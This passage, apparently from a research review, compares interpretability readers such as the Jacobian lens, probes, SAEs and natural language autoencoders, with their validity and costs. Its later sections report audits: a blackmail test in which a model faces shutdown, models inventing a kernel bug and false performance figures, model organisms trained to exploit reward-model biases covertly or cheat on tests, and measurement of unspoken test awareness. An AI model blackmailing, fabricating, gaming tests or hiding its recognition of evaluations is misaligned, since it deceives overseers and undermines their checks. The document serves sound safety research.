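Besides the running character count, a model can use grammatical information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model produced an adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered correctly, and adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. In a similar test with the past tense, the model continued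 in the right tense either way, but the lens showed "past" only when the question was about when the events took place.

In both conditions the model chose a word that fit the grammar, so something in the activations must have reflected the grammar. The model may have stored the label "adjective" somewhere else, or it may only have favored certain words and created the label when the question required one. Either way, a word's absence from the lens is poor evidence that the model isn't using what the word refers to.

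To test how much the model relies on what the lens shows, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, since removing those would trivially change the output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage hardly changed. Translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

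In some tasks, the decisive information is entirely outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether a model accepts a claim when the prompt includes a certificate. Replacing the whole activation at the certificate with one from another prompt reduced acceptance to zero. Replacing only the part that J-lens vectors capture left acceptance at 45 to 47 per cent, while replacing only the rest reduced it to zero again. This held for sets of 5 to 200 J-lens vectors. A random change of the same size outside the J-space left acceptance at 35 per cent, so disruption explains only part of the drop. At that position the lens showed words such as "but" and "instead", which wouldn't have led anyone to the right explanation.

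Information can also be stored outside the residual stream. In the Mamba-2 model, a Jacobian lens on the residual stream scored 0.460 on the order-of-operations prompts, while one on the recurrent state scored 0.795. Both lenses read the same network, so the lower score is partly due to where the researchers looked.

### What the replications found

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Nanda reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. The team built a Jacobian lens from 25 prompts and wrote new test sets because the original questions were too hard for the model. For comparison, they ran the logit lens and tried swapping the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

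The multilingual results held for both finding concepts and changing answers, and the results on misspelt words held too. Swaps also had a weak effect on the model's answer about which item it was thinking of. Nanda counts the association set as a success despite low scores, because the test accepted only one word per passage and related words ranked far above unrelated ones. That judgement is reasonable but is based on reading the lists by eye. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda suggests that the model was too weak or the team made a mistake, but the results don't show whether the cause was one of these or a failure of the lens.

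The multi-hop result shows why the answer control matters. In Qwen, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, which on its own would have counted as a replication, but swapping the answer directly worked better throughout. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could manage were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, which may differ by little more than a "capital city" direction. So Qwen may not have been reasoning in two steps on those questions. This doesn't undermine the result for Sonnet 4.5, where the two swaps took effect at different depths, but anyone who repeats the experiment on another model also has to repeat the control.

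The failed replication on GPT-2 also included a larger version of the model, with 355 million parameters. The Jacobian lens again ranked the next token lower than the logit lens did, at 22 of 23 layers. These results agree with those of Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens to be worst at next-token prediction. The replication's write-up nevertheless presented the results as evidence against the claim that the Jacobian lens corrects for changing coordinates.

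One test measured the probability that each lens gave to the next few words of the text. The Jacobian lens should have had an advantage, because it averages over effects on later positions, but it lost, and on the larger model the gap was wider for words further ahead. This result is a better objection to the lens. However, the replication didn't test whether the lens can find a concept that never appears in the text, which is different from predicting upcoming words. The replication also used a model on which the logit lens works unusually well. The Jacobian lens may well be useless on models this small, but these measurements can't establish that.

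The GPT-2 experiments also show that the lens can be sensitive to how it is built. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each text out of the average improved the lens's typical rank for the next token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The first few positions often have extremely large activations, which can dominate an average. The standard recipe leaves out the first 16 tokens.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

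Common words can inflate the Jacobian lens's scores as well as the logit lens's. In the GPT-2 experiments, the Jacobian lens seemed to recover when only the largest 1 per cent of the numbers in its matrix were kept, beating the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining numbers belonged to a few of GPT-2's outlier dimensions, which are large whatever the text. The score had improved because the lens was returning common tokens, and the only way to notice was to look at the readings themselves.

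Other tokens may have an advantage unrelated to how often they appear in the text being read. Nanda suspects that English words have longer rows in W_U than their translations, perhaps because they are more common in training. A longer row makes a token's scores vary more, so an English word reaches the top of the list more often, even if the activation points no more towards it than towards its Chinese translation. The lens could therefore show English words even if the model has no bias towards English. The text used to build a Jacobian lens can have a similar effect.

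A reader may also detect a concept merely because the prompt mentions it. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) introduces MAEM, a reader that generates texts that strongly activate a given direction. In a test on 21 topics, the researchers told a model either to mention the topic or to focus on it while processing an unrelated sentence. MAEM named the topic in 12 cases (57 per cent) when the model was told to mention it, but in only 5 (24 per cent) when it was told to focus on it. The exact gap is uncertain with so few topics, but these results offer little evidence that MAEM was detecting what the model was concentrating on.

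The Jacobian lens has a milder form of the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept could make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it did. A control prompt should therefore contain the same words as the test prompt and differ only in what the model has to do with them. The part-of-speech experiment comes close, since it changes only the question before the passage.

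### When two readers agree

If no single test can show that a reading is faithful, agreement between different reading methods might help. Patchscopes is a useful comparison because it reads the activation with a language model rather than a fixed matrix. Researchers insert the activation into the model while it processes another prompt, such as one asking for a description, and the model generates a response. The response can be several words long, so Patchscopes avoids the single-token limit of a lens.

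The weakness of asking a language model to describe an inserted activation is that the model can write something plausible whatever it receives. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites evidence that familiar word associations can override what the activation carries. For example, if the description begins with "black", the model may continue with "hole" because the two words often appear together. The wording of the second prompt and the layer where the activation is inserted can also affect the result.

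Li and colleagues tested whether a model had already settled on its final answer at each step of its written reasoning. They used the logit lens's probability for the answer as their measure and compared it with Patchscopes. The two methods agreed on 75.6 per cent of steps in the middle of the network and 74.7 per cent at the final layer. When they disagreed, Patchscopes nearly always found the answer and the logit lens did not. The reverse never happened in the middle layers and happened on 1.5 per cent of steps at the final layer.

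Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is a conservative measure that rarely shows an answer too early. The figures support that, provided Patchscopes is reliable. The disagreement at the final layer is harder to interpret. The logit lens is exact there, because it is the model's real output step, and between two steps of reasoning the next token usually isn't the final answer. When Patchscopes produces the answer anyway, agreement rates can't show whether the activation already carried it for later use or it was computed in the Patchscopes forward pass.

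The logit lens also agreed with a tuned lens on at least 99.2 per cent of steps. This is weaker support than it looks, because both lenses end with W_U and so share some errors. Both also usually output "no answer yet", so they would agree on most steps even if they differed on those where either gives an answer. A better comparison would count only the steps on which at least one lens gives an answer.

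### Whether a probe reads what drives the output

Probes need causal tests just as much as lenses do, because a probe may detect a concept that has little to do with what the model says next. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, examined this by tracing where a probe's score comes from. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a network that reproduces the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned features:

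MLP(h) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Each f is a feature's strength, each d is the direction it writes, and b is a constant. Because the sum is linear in the strengths, the researchers could trace how much each feature contributed to the probe's score or to the next token's score. For every prompt, this gave one set of features for the probe and another for the next token. They then removed the features that belonged to only one set.

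The table shows what happened with a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B.

| Features removed | Average probe score | Prompts on which the next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those that affect only the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those that affect only the next token | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those that affect both | 36.5 | 38% |

The probe's score and the model's output therefore depend on partly different computations. For example, when a report quotes an insult, the model may represent the insult as toxic while correctly predicting that the next word is "removed". The researchers chose features that contribute to the probe's score, so removing them was bound to lower it, but it is informative that the next token stayed the same.

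The separation isn't complete. Removing the shared features lowered the probe's score even more than removing the probe's own features, and changed the next token on over a third of prompts. The separation was even weaker for a probe trained to detect true statements, where removing the probe's own features reduced its score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the next tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, removing the truthfulness probe's own features had almost no effect on the probe.

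Palit and colleagues looked only at the next token. The model's representation of toxicity might affect its output several sentences later, for example whether it refuses a request. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a probe reads the cause of an output, but it doesn't show that the concept has no effect on behaviour. To claim an effect, a researcher has to name the output that should change and test whether it does, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) does by changing visual concepts in models that process images.

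### Is there a right answer to check against?

Recovery tests assume that someone knows what the activation should contain. Researchers look for "spider" because a person would use it as a step in solving the problem. If the model reaches "8" without that step, the test penalizes a lens for correctly not showing "spider".

Some researchers think the model's own output can show the correct reading of an activation. One proposal is to block everything that later attention layers would bring in from other positions, run the activation through the rest of the network alone, and treat the token that comes out as the activation's true meaning. This method needs no training data or second model, so two people who apply it to the same activation will get the same result.

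The procedure gives a unique result, but not necessarily the right one. It defines an activation's meaning as what the model would output under conditions that never occur in normal use. It also assigns each activation a single token, although the activation at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" may carry information about basketball, Chicago and much else for later positions to retrieve. Blocking the connections between positions removes the steps that would show how the model uses this information. The procedure answers one question about an activation precisely, but there is little reason to judge every method of reading activations by that answer.

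Researchers can also test a method on cases where they already know the contents. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* took 500 single-token words, such as "airport", and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". Its Concept Lens built a vector from the two pieces, and in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases the closest of the 500 Jacobian lens vectors was the one for the original word. The method therefore combines pieces of words very reliably. But because the comparison vectors come from the Jacobian lens, the test would miss any fault in that lens.

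Researchers can also insert a concept themselves, so they know it is there. Such tests bear on a dispute about natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary sentences. Gurnee and colleagues used NLAs as a reference in some case studies, but Nanda isn't confident that they are accurate enough for that. In a forum post, Viswanath reports splitting concept vectors into the part that J-lens vectors capture and the remainder, then injecting each part into a model. When the remainder was injected, the model denied noticing anything and never named the concept, but an NLA's descriptions named it almost every time. Injecting the remainder also raised the log-probability of the concept's word by 21 nats, which multiplies its probability by more than a billion, so it clearly had some effect on the model.

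Viswanath then combined the J-space part of one concept with the remaining part of another. The model named only the first concept, while the NLA named both. This supports the NLA's accuracy on injected vectors, though an injection is much cleaner than the mixture in an ordinary activation. Someone who used the model's report as the ground truth would have marked the NLA wrong for naming the second concept, even though Viswanath had injected it.

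## What each method costs to build and run

Building a method takes compute, sometimes labelled examples, and someone who can judge whether it works. Running it takes extra computation for every token it reads. A method can be easy to run but hard to build, or the reverse. For example, a probe takes almost no compute to run, but somebody has to write its examples. The logit lens doesn't have to be built, but it scores the whole vocabulary for every token.

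### Building a Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no labels, so its main cost is compute. Each backward pass gives one row of the matrix from one prompt, for every layer at once, so

backward passes = number of prompts × activation width.

With activations of 5,120 numbers, each prompt would take 5,120 passes. The thousand prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used would therefore take 5.12 million passes, and ten prompts would take 51,200. The prompts are short, though, and the software can run many passes at once.

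Reported times vary widely. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an analysis by a research engineer, gives 22.4 seconds per prompt for a small GPT-2 model on one L4, a modest data-centre GPU. Nanda reports in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that four prompts took about an hour for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight H200s, which are much faster GPUs. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, the description of a published lens for the Inkling model, reports an 18.6-hour run on sixteen H200s.

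| Model | Prompts | Total GPU-hours | GPU-hours per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million parameters | 1,000 | 6 to 7 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 4 | About 8 | About 2 |
| Inkling, activations of 6,144 numbers | 250 | About 300 | About 1.2 |

The easiest way to reduce compute is to use fewer prompts. At the same rate, ten prompts would have taken about 12 GPU-hours for Inkling instead of 300. Nanda's team used 25 prompts for its main replication. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* compared lenses from 1 to 1,000 prompts on a model that also processes images. The lens's directions changed from layer to layer in much the same way at 100 prompts as at 1,000, though this comparison didn't measure the accuracy of the readings.

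*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) uses a cheaper approximation, with eight backward passes per prompt instead of several thousand. Each pass starts from a vector c of random numbers and gives g = Jᵀc. Averaged over many random vectors,

J = average of c gᵀ.

Using random vectors takes 800 passes for 100 prompts, while the exact method would take 512,000 at a width of 5,120. However, the random vectors add noise. With N independent vectors, the typical error in a token's score is about 1/√N of the highest score that a row of that length could get, or 3.5 per cent for 800 vectors. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a few scores will be off by more than four times as much, which could put an unrelated word near the top.

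Someone who needs only a few words can avoid both the full computation and this noise. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexical Reference Frames* that multiplying a vector by the transposed Jacobian takes a single backward pass. Starting the pass from the row of W_U for "spider", adjusted for the final normalization, gives one prompt's contribution to the J-lens vector for "spider" at every layer. Twenty words and 25 prompts therefore take 500 passes instead of 128,000.

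A similar shortcut helps decode a single vector, such as a probe's direction. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) multiplies vectors by the Jacobian in a constant number of passes, without forming the matrix. This requires a slower implementation of attention, because the fast ones don't support second derivatives.

The method doesn't require much specialist skill. Nanda found that a coding agent could reproduce it fairly well from the paper. Checking the result is harder, because the test questions must be ones the model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

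### Building the other readers

A tuned lens needs no labels either, but it does need training, and its size grows with the square of the activation width. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the matrices contain 537 million trainable numbers. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, wanted 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, so that they could read the attention blocks and MLPs as well as the residual stream. With full matrices, the lenses' weights, gradients and optimizer records would have filled 388 GB, about ten times the memory of one of their GPUs. They instead wrote each matrix as

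A = I + s B C,

where I is the identity, s is a fixed scale, B has only 64 columns and C only 64 rows. This reduced the 388 GB to 6.1 GB. On GPT-2 Small, the reduced lens gave the same top token as the full one 89 per cent of the time at the final layer, but only 57 per cent at the first. The smaller matrices therefore cost the least accuracy at late layers.

An SAE is usually larger still, because it stores two vectors for every dictionary entry, one for the encoder and one for the decoder. At a width of 5,120, a dictionary of 16,384 entries has about 168 million trainable parameters and one with a million entries has over ten billion, compared with 26 million per layer for a Jacobian lens. The SAE also needs many activations to train on, and its entries then need names. Nanda judges that the Jacobian lens takes fewer resources to make and has fewer choices to get right.

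Finding the heads for a concept lens takes many forward passes but no gradients. Testing each of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads on the same 1,024 words takes about a million passes on short prompts.

Training a probe takes very little compute, just one forward pass per example and then a small regression. Most of the effort goes into the examples. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe used 306 pairs, and the DeepMind team's probe for harmful requests used 4,046 prompts. Templates and language models can produce examples on this scale with little effort. Checking whether the probe has learned the right concept takes more work, because the test data must differ from the training data in ways that expose shortcuts. Cooney and colleagues had to train 13 models to test lie detectors, which is far more work than fitting a detector.

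The cost of reading phrases of several tokens depends heavily on the method. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* compares three on Qwen3.6-27B.

| Method | Layers covered | A100 GPU-hours to prepare | API fees | Storage | Typical time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 | None | 5 GiB | 4.4 s |
| Template lens | 52 | 20–30 | $1,500–2,000 | 43 GiB | 0.56 s |
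| Oracle lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 | None | 169 GiB | 5.1 s |

The figures in the first two rows don't include the Jacobian lens, which both methods need. The oracle lens figure is an extrapolation from short trial runs by the Concept Lens team, whose method competes with it. The template lens takes more preparation but saves about four seconds per query. If each query occupies one GPU, the time saved would match the preparation time after roughly 20,000 to 30,000 queries, even without counting the fees.

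### What one token costs to read

Suppose a model has activations of 5,120 numbers, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 64 layers, and needs 27 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) to process one token. A linear probe takes one dot product, which is 5,120 multiply-adds. A Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a square matrix and then by W_U:

5,120 × 5,120 + 150,000 × 5,120 ≈ 26 million + 768 million = 794 million.

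Almost all of this compute goes to scoring the vocabulary, so the logit lens uses hardly any less. An SAE computes a dot product for every dictionary entry, but it can skip the decoder if nobody needs the reconstructed activation.

| Reader | Multiply-adds per token | Share of the model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 5,120 | 0.00002% |
| Attention probe with eight sets of vectors | 82,000 | 0.0003% |
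| SAE with 16,384 entries, one layer | 84 million | 0.3% |
| Logit lens, one layer | 768 million | 2.8% |
| Jacobian or tuned lens, one layer | 794 million | 2.9% |
| SAE with about a million entries, one layer | 5.4 billion | 20% |
| Jacobian lens, 25 layers | 19.9 billion | 74% |

These shares are a good guide to the extra time when a GPU processes many tokens at once. When a model writes one token at a time for one user, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. The GPU can fetch W_U once for all 25 readings, so the lens adds only about 5 per cent to the weights fetched.

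Saving activations from 25 layers to read later takes up 256 kilobytes of storage per token at two bytes per number, or 256 GB for a million tokens.

Gu and colleagues propose a method that avoids most of the work of building a lens but takes more compute to run. It passes each activation through the later layers again, with limited attention to earlier positions, instead of summarising those layers in a matrix. Reading every layer of a text this way takes as much compute as about 65 forward passes in the example model. By their formula, a Jacobian lens fitted on 25 prompts takes less compute overall after about 2,000 texts. The readings also closely follow the model's eventual output from the middle layers onwards, so this method would probably miss "spider", as the tuned lens does.

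### A J-lens vector costs the same as a probe

The 74 per cent figure applies only to ranking the whole vocabulary at 25 layers. Checking for one word at one layer takes one dot product with the word's J-lens vector, or 5,120 multiply-adds, the same as a probe. Checking for twenty words at all 25 layers takes 2.56 million multiply-adds, about 0.01 per cent of the model's own computation.

Once built, a probe and a J-lens vector are each a list of 5,120 numbers to multiply with the activation. The probe's direction separates labelled examples, while the J-lens vector measures how strongly a small change to the activation would push the model towards saying a word. Both take the same computation to run, so for a concept that someone has already chosen, the better choice is whichever detects it more reliably. The same applies to a single SAE entry, unless its strength depends on the other entries,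 as in a top-k SAE.

Restricting a lens to chosen words has two drawbacks. It can no longer turn up a word that nobody thought of, and it gives a score instead of a rank, because finding out whether "spider" comes first requires the scores of all the other tokens. The score also needs some care. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, the lens's full score for a word is

(v · h) / r(J h),

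where v is the word's J-lens vector and r is the scale factor from the final normalization. This factor doesn't affect the order of the words for one activation, but it changes from one activation to the next. Someone who compares scores across texts can compute it for about 26 million multiply-adds, or 0.1 per cent of the forward pass.

Alternatively, one can leave out the factor and set a threshold directly on v · h. Although a J-lens vector gives a direction without labels, choosing a threshold still requires labeled texts in either case. Harmless texts are needed to measure how often the word scores highly by accident, and texts with the concept are needed to measure how many the threshold catches.

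Cheap readers can run on every token, with a full lens reserved for the conversations they flag.

### Rebuilding after an update

Developers often update their models, and each update can change the directions a reading method depends on. The logit lens uses the new weights automatically. A head concept lens needs the new OV matrices added up, and the best heads may have changed. A Jacobian lens needs new backward passes. For a model that changes every week, repeating a 300 GPU-hour fit would be a burden, but a fit with ten prompts, or with only the words of interest, would not.

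Researchers sometimes reuse an old lens on a new version of a model instead of refitting it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied a Jacobian lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B to three later versions. The lens stays the same, so any difference in the readings must come from the activations. But the activations may differ because the model represents other concepts, or because it stores the same concepts along slightly different directions. Refitting the lens on the newest version and comparing the two lenses on a few dozen prompts would help separate these explanations.

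Probes are quick to refit, but not all their labels carry over to a new model. A label for whether a message concerns a failing dam still applies, but someone has to recheck labels for whether a false statement is a lie, because those depend on what the model believes. An SAE is the hardest to replace, because training a new dictionary from scratch produces different entries and the old names no longer apply. Continuing to train the old dictionary should preserve more of them, though someone would still need to check the names. Every kind of reader needs its thresholds reset, even one that looks unchanged.

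### Who can build and run each reader

All these methods need access to activations, which companies that sell a model as an online service don't normally give their customers. In practice, only the developer, outside auditors to whom the developer grants access, and people working with a model whose weights are public can use them. Neuronpedia offers Jacobian lenses to download for some public models, so users of those models don't have to build their own. The downloads can be quite small. The lens that *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* used for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 1.04 GB.

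Probes and SAEs need only the model's activations, so a developer could let an auditor build them without sharing the weights. The logit lens and the tuned lens also need the final normalization and W_U. Training a tuned lens requires gradients only through the lens and the model's output step. A head concept lens needs the attention weights and a way to replace one head's output during a run.

The Jacobian lens is the most demanding to build because it needs gradients through the model's later layers. Software for serving models often doesn't support computing these gradients, and compressed weights make it harder. The Inkling lens, for instance, required code that could differentiate through weights stored in a four-bit format. Nanda expects that for models too large for one machine, most of the difficulty will be getting the backward pass to work at all.

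Gradients are needed only to build the J-lens. A developer can compute its vectors on a research copy of the model, then give these few lists of numbers to the serving system or to an auditor who can access activations but not weights. An auditor needs more access to test whether the model uses what a reading method finds, because the test requires changing activations during a run as well as recording them.

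## Using readings to investigate a model before release

Before releasing a model, developers run it through many simulated situations and look for bad behaviour. When the model does something odd, such as ignoring a search result or reporting a bug that doesn't exist, an auditor has to find out why. The cause could be a mistake, a suspicion that the situation is a test, or an intention to deceive, and the model's written reasoning may leave out the cause.

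*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls this work model forensics and divides it into forming hypotheses and confirming them. Nanda thinks the Jacobian lens is clearly useful for forming hypotheses but weaker at confirming them, and expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

### The blackmail test

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at selected positions in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" on the emails about the affair; "threat", "survival" and "preservation" on the shutdown announcement; and "leverage", "murder" and "solution" just before the reply.

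These words don't establish that the model was planning blackmail. The emails would make most readers think of leverage, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested that the model might be behaving well because it had recognised a test.

To check this, the researchers collected 28 tokens related to testing and artificiality, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", from the lens's readings on six versions of the prompt. They then ran each version 30 times with the J-lens vectors for these tokens removed at every position, across the layers where the lens works.

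| | Normal model | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model's reasoning called the situation a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which the model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail was wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was only one cause of the good behaviour.

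Nanda objects that removing a word's direction may only stop the model from writing the word. If a model writes "this is a test" in its reasoning, that sentence becomes part of its input and makes it more likely to behave as if it were being tested. Preventing the sentence could therefore change the behaviour even if recognising the test without writing it down had no effect. A useful control would be to ban the 28 tokens from the output without changing the activations.

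Nanda still expects some real effect, because the normal model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to raise the blackmail rate to 7 per cent, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent. This calculation is rough, because the runs share six prompts, and runs in which the model happened not to mention a test may differ from those in which it couldn't.

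An SAE provided some further support. One of its entries was most active on technical passages, including ones about neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so an auditor might have labelled it "technical writing". But the Jacobian lens decoded its direction as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the entry was also active on hoax science papers and on the blackmail prompt. When it was suppressed, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. The SAE found this direction without the lens, but Nanda's objection applies here too, because the experiment measured only the model's output.

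### Cases from other audits

In another audit, an automated agent invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about. The model searched for interpretability research, and the agent returned made-up results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model's reply left these supposed events out and described research progress that the model had invented.

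The lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" inside the false results. The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in a model's input to manipulate it. Nanda was very impressed because he had not thought of this explanation when he first read the transcript. It explains why the model ignored the false results, but not why it made up others. Gurnee and colleagues describe no intervention in this case. One could test the explanation by presenting the same claims in a source that the model has more reason to trust and checking whether it reports them.

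The lens was less informative in several audits of Claude Opus 4.6 where the transcript already showed the bad behaviour. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" on the verb "add", before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. In another audit, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed false performance figures into a file. These readings suggest that the model represented its actions as deceptive, which is hard to tell from the text alone. Nanda considers them weak evidence that the lens would help find hidden deception, because it might show the same words in many harmless cases.

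Another case shows how such a false alarm could arise. A tool returned a wrong value, and the model reported the correct one without mentioning the difference. The lens had shown "hiding" before the tool returned anything, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute that word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Right after the wrong value, the lens showed "secret", which could look like an intention to deceive to someone who hadn't seen the earlier reading.

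### Models trained to misbehave

Nobody knows for certain what the right explanation is with a production model, so researchers also test readers on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known fault.

One such model learned that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as supposedly preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens at the start of its replies to three kinds of prompt: unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests related to one of the biases, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens for all three kinds, most often for requests related to a bias. The Jacobian lens showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden objective,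 and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained model.

Nanda counts this among the most impressive results because many researchers had originally needed some time to find the objective. However, narrow training may make a model represent its training subject regardless of the prompt, so an objective that a real model picked up during much broader training might be harder to see.

The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. The researchers compared four versions: one without this training, one trained on documents describing such cheats, one that then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and one that afterwards received safety training. They gave each version 40 ordinary programming requests and looked for words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the lens readings. The readings were clearest when the researchers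 forced the reply to begin with "I". On a request for a function to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "code" and "request" for the first version, and "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately" for the other three.

It is unclear how much of this reflects an intention to deceive. The words were already common after the model was trained on the documents, before it was rewarded for cheating, so the lens may have been detecting what the documents were about. But the words became more common when the model learned to cheat and less common after safety training, so they do follow its behaviour to some extent. A better control would be a model that was trained on documents about the same cheats and then learned not to use them.

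### Descriptions instead of single words

With these readings, an auditor has to build an explanation from a list of separate words. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) address this limitation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One receives an activation and writes a short description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As with an SAE, training reduces the reconstruction error, so the description has to contain the information the second model needs.

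Both models start as copies of the model under investigation, but the second keeps only the layers up to the one being read. Their training starts with summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction of the activation. After training, the NLAs' reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

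The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements were more often true when they described a text's general theme than when they gave specific details, and more often true when they were repeated at several nearby tokens. However, they could check only statements about the text, because there is no similar way to check statements about what the model suspects.

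In their best case, the researchers traced why an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message from someone drinking vodka late at night. The NLA's descriptions presented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. The NLA's descriptions had helped them decide where to look, but they confirmed the explanation by finding such examples in the training data.

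They also investigated a misreported tool result similar to the one where the Jacobian lens showed "secret". The correct answer to a calculation was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that value. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which suggests that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of which SAE entries contributed to the answer also found that the model relied more on its own earlier result than on the tool's output.

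Another experiment avoids Nanda's objection to the blackmail test. The researchers told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, then had a user ask for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description of the activation at one token of the system prompt, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and rebuilt an activation from each version. When they added the difference to the model's activation at that token, the model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change. The edit contained no instruction to say an odd number, so it can't have worked merely by promoting or suppressing a word in the answer.

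### Measuring evaluation awareness

Auditors also want to know how often a model recognises a test without saying so, because its good behaviour might not carry over to normal use. Gurnee and colleagues turned the Jacobian lens's readings into a simple score:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words.

The probabilities come from the lens, and the score is an average over the layers where the lens works. Subtracting the values for unrelated words corrects for differences that affect the whole vocabulary.

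They compared this score with an NLA at the start of about 94,000 replies from audits of Opus 4.6. The NLA flagged 198 of them, or 0.2 per cent, as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one 85 per cent of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but not enough to find such rare cases automatically. Even with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the score would wrongly flag about 940 positions, nearly five times as many as the NLA flagged. The NLA may also be wrong, so this comparison can't establish the accuracy of either method.

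Three further tests didn't rely on the NLA's verdicts. Adding a direction for "test" to the activations raised the score in all six sets of evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the score. This is unsurprising, because the direction came from prompts that told the model it was being tested, so adding it will probably raise related words in the lens.

Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests is a better test because it changes only the input. It lowered the average score in all eleven sets, and the drop was clear in eight. The last test compared 16 evaluations with real use. Twelve scored higher than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but only 10 scored higher than its internal chat conversations. The score can therefore help compare two versions of an evaluation, but a high score isn't a reliable way to tell an evaluation from real use.

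Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had run similar tests with the NLA. For each transcript, they took readings at 50 random tokens of the model's replies and counted the model as aware of being tested if any description mentioned a test. They found awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those evaluations the model never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

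On the blackmail test, NLA readings showed awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. The replies were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the relevant part. The percentages therefore depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled, and are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model believes it is being tested.

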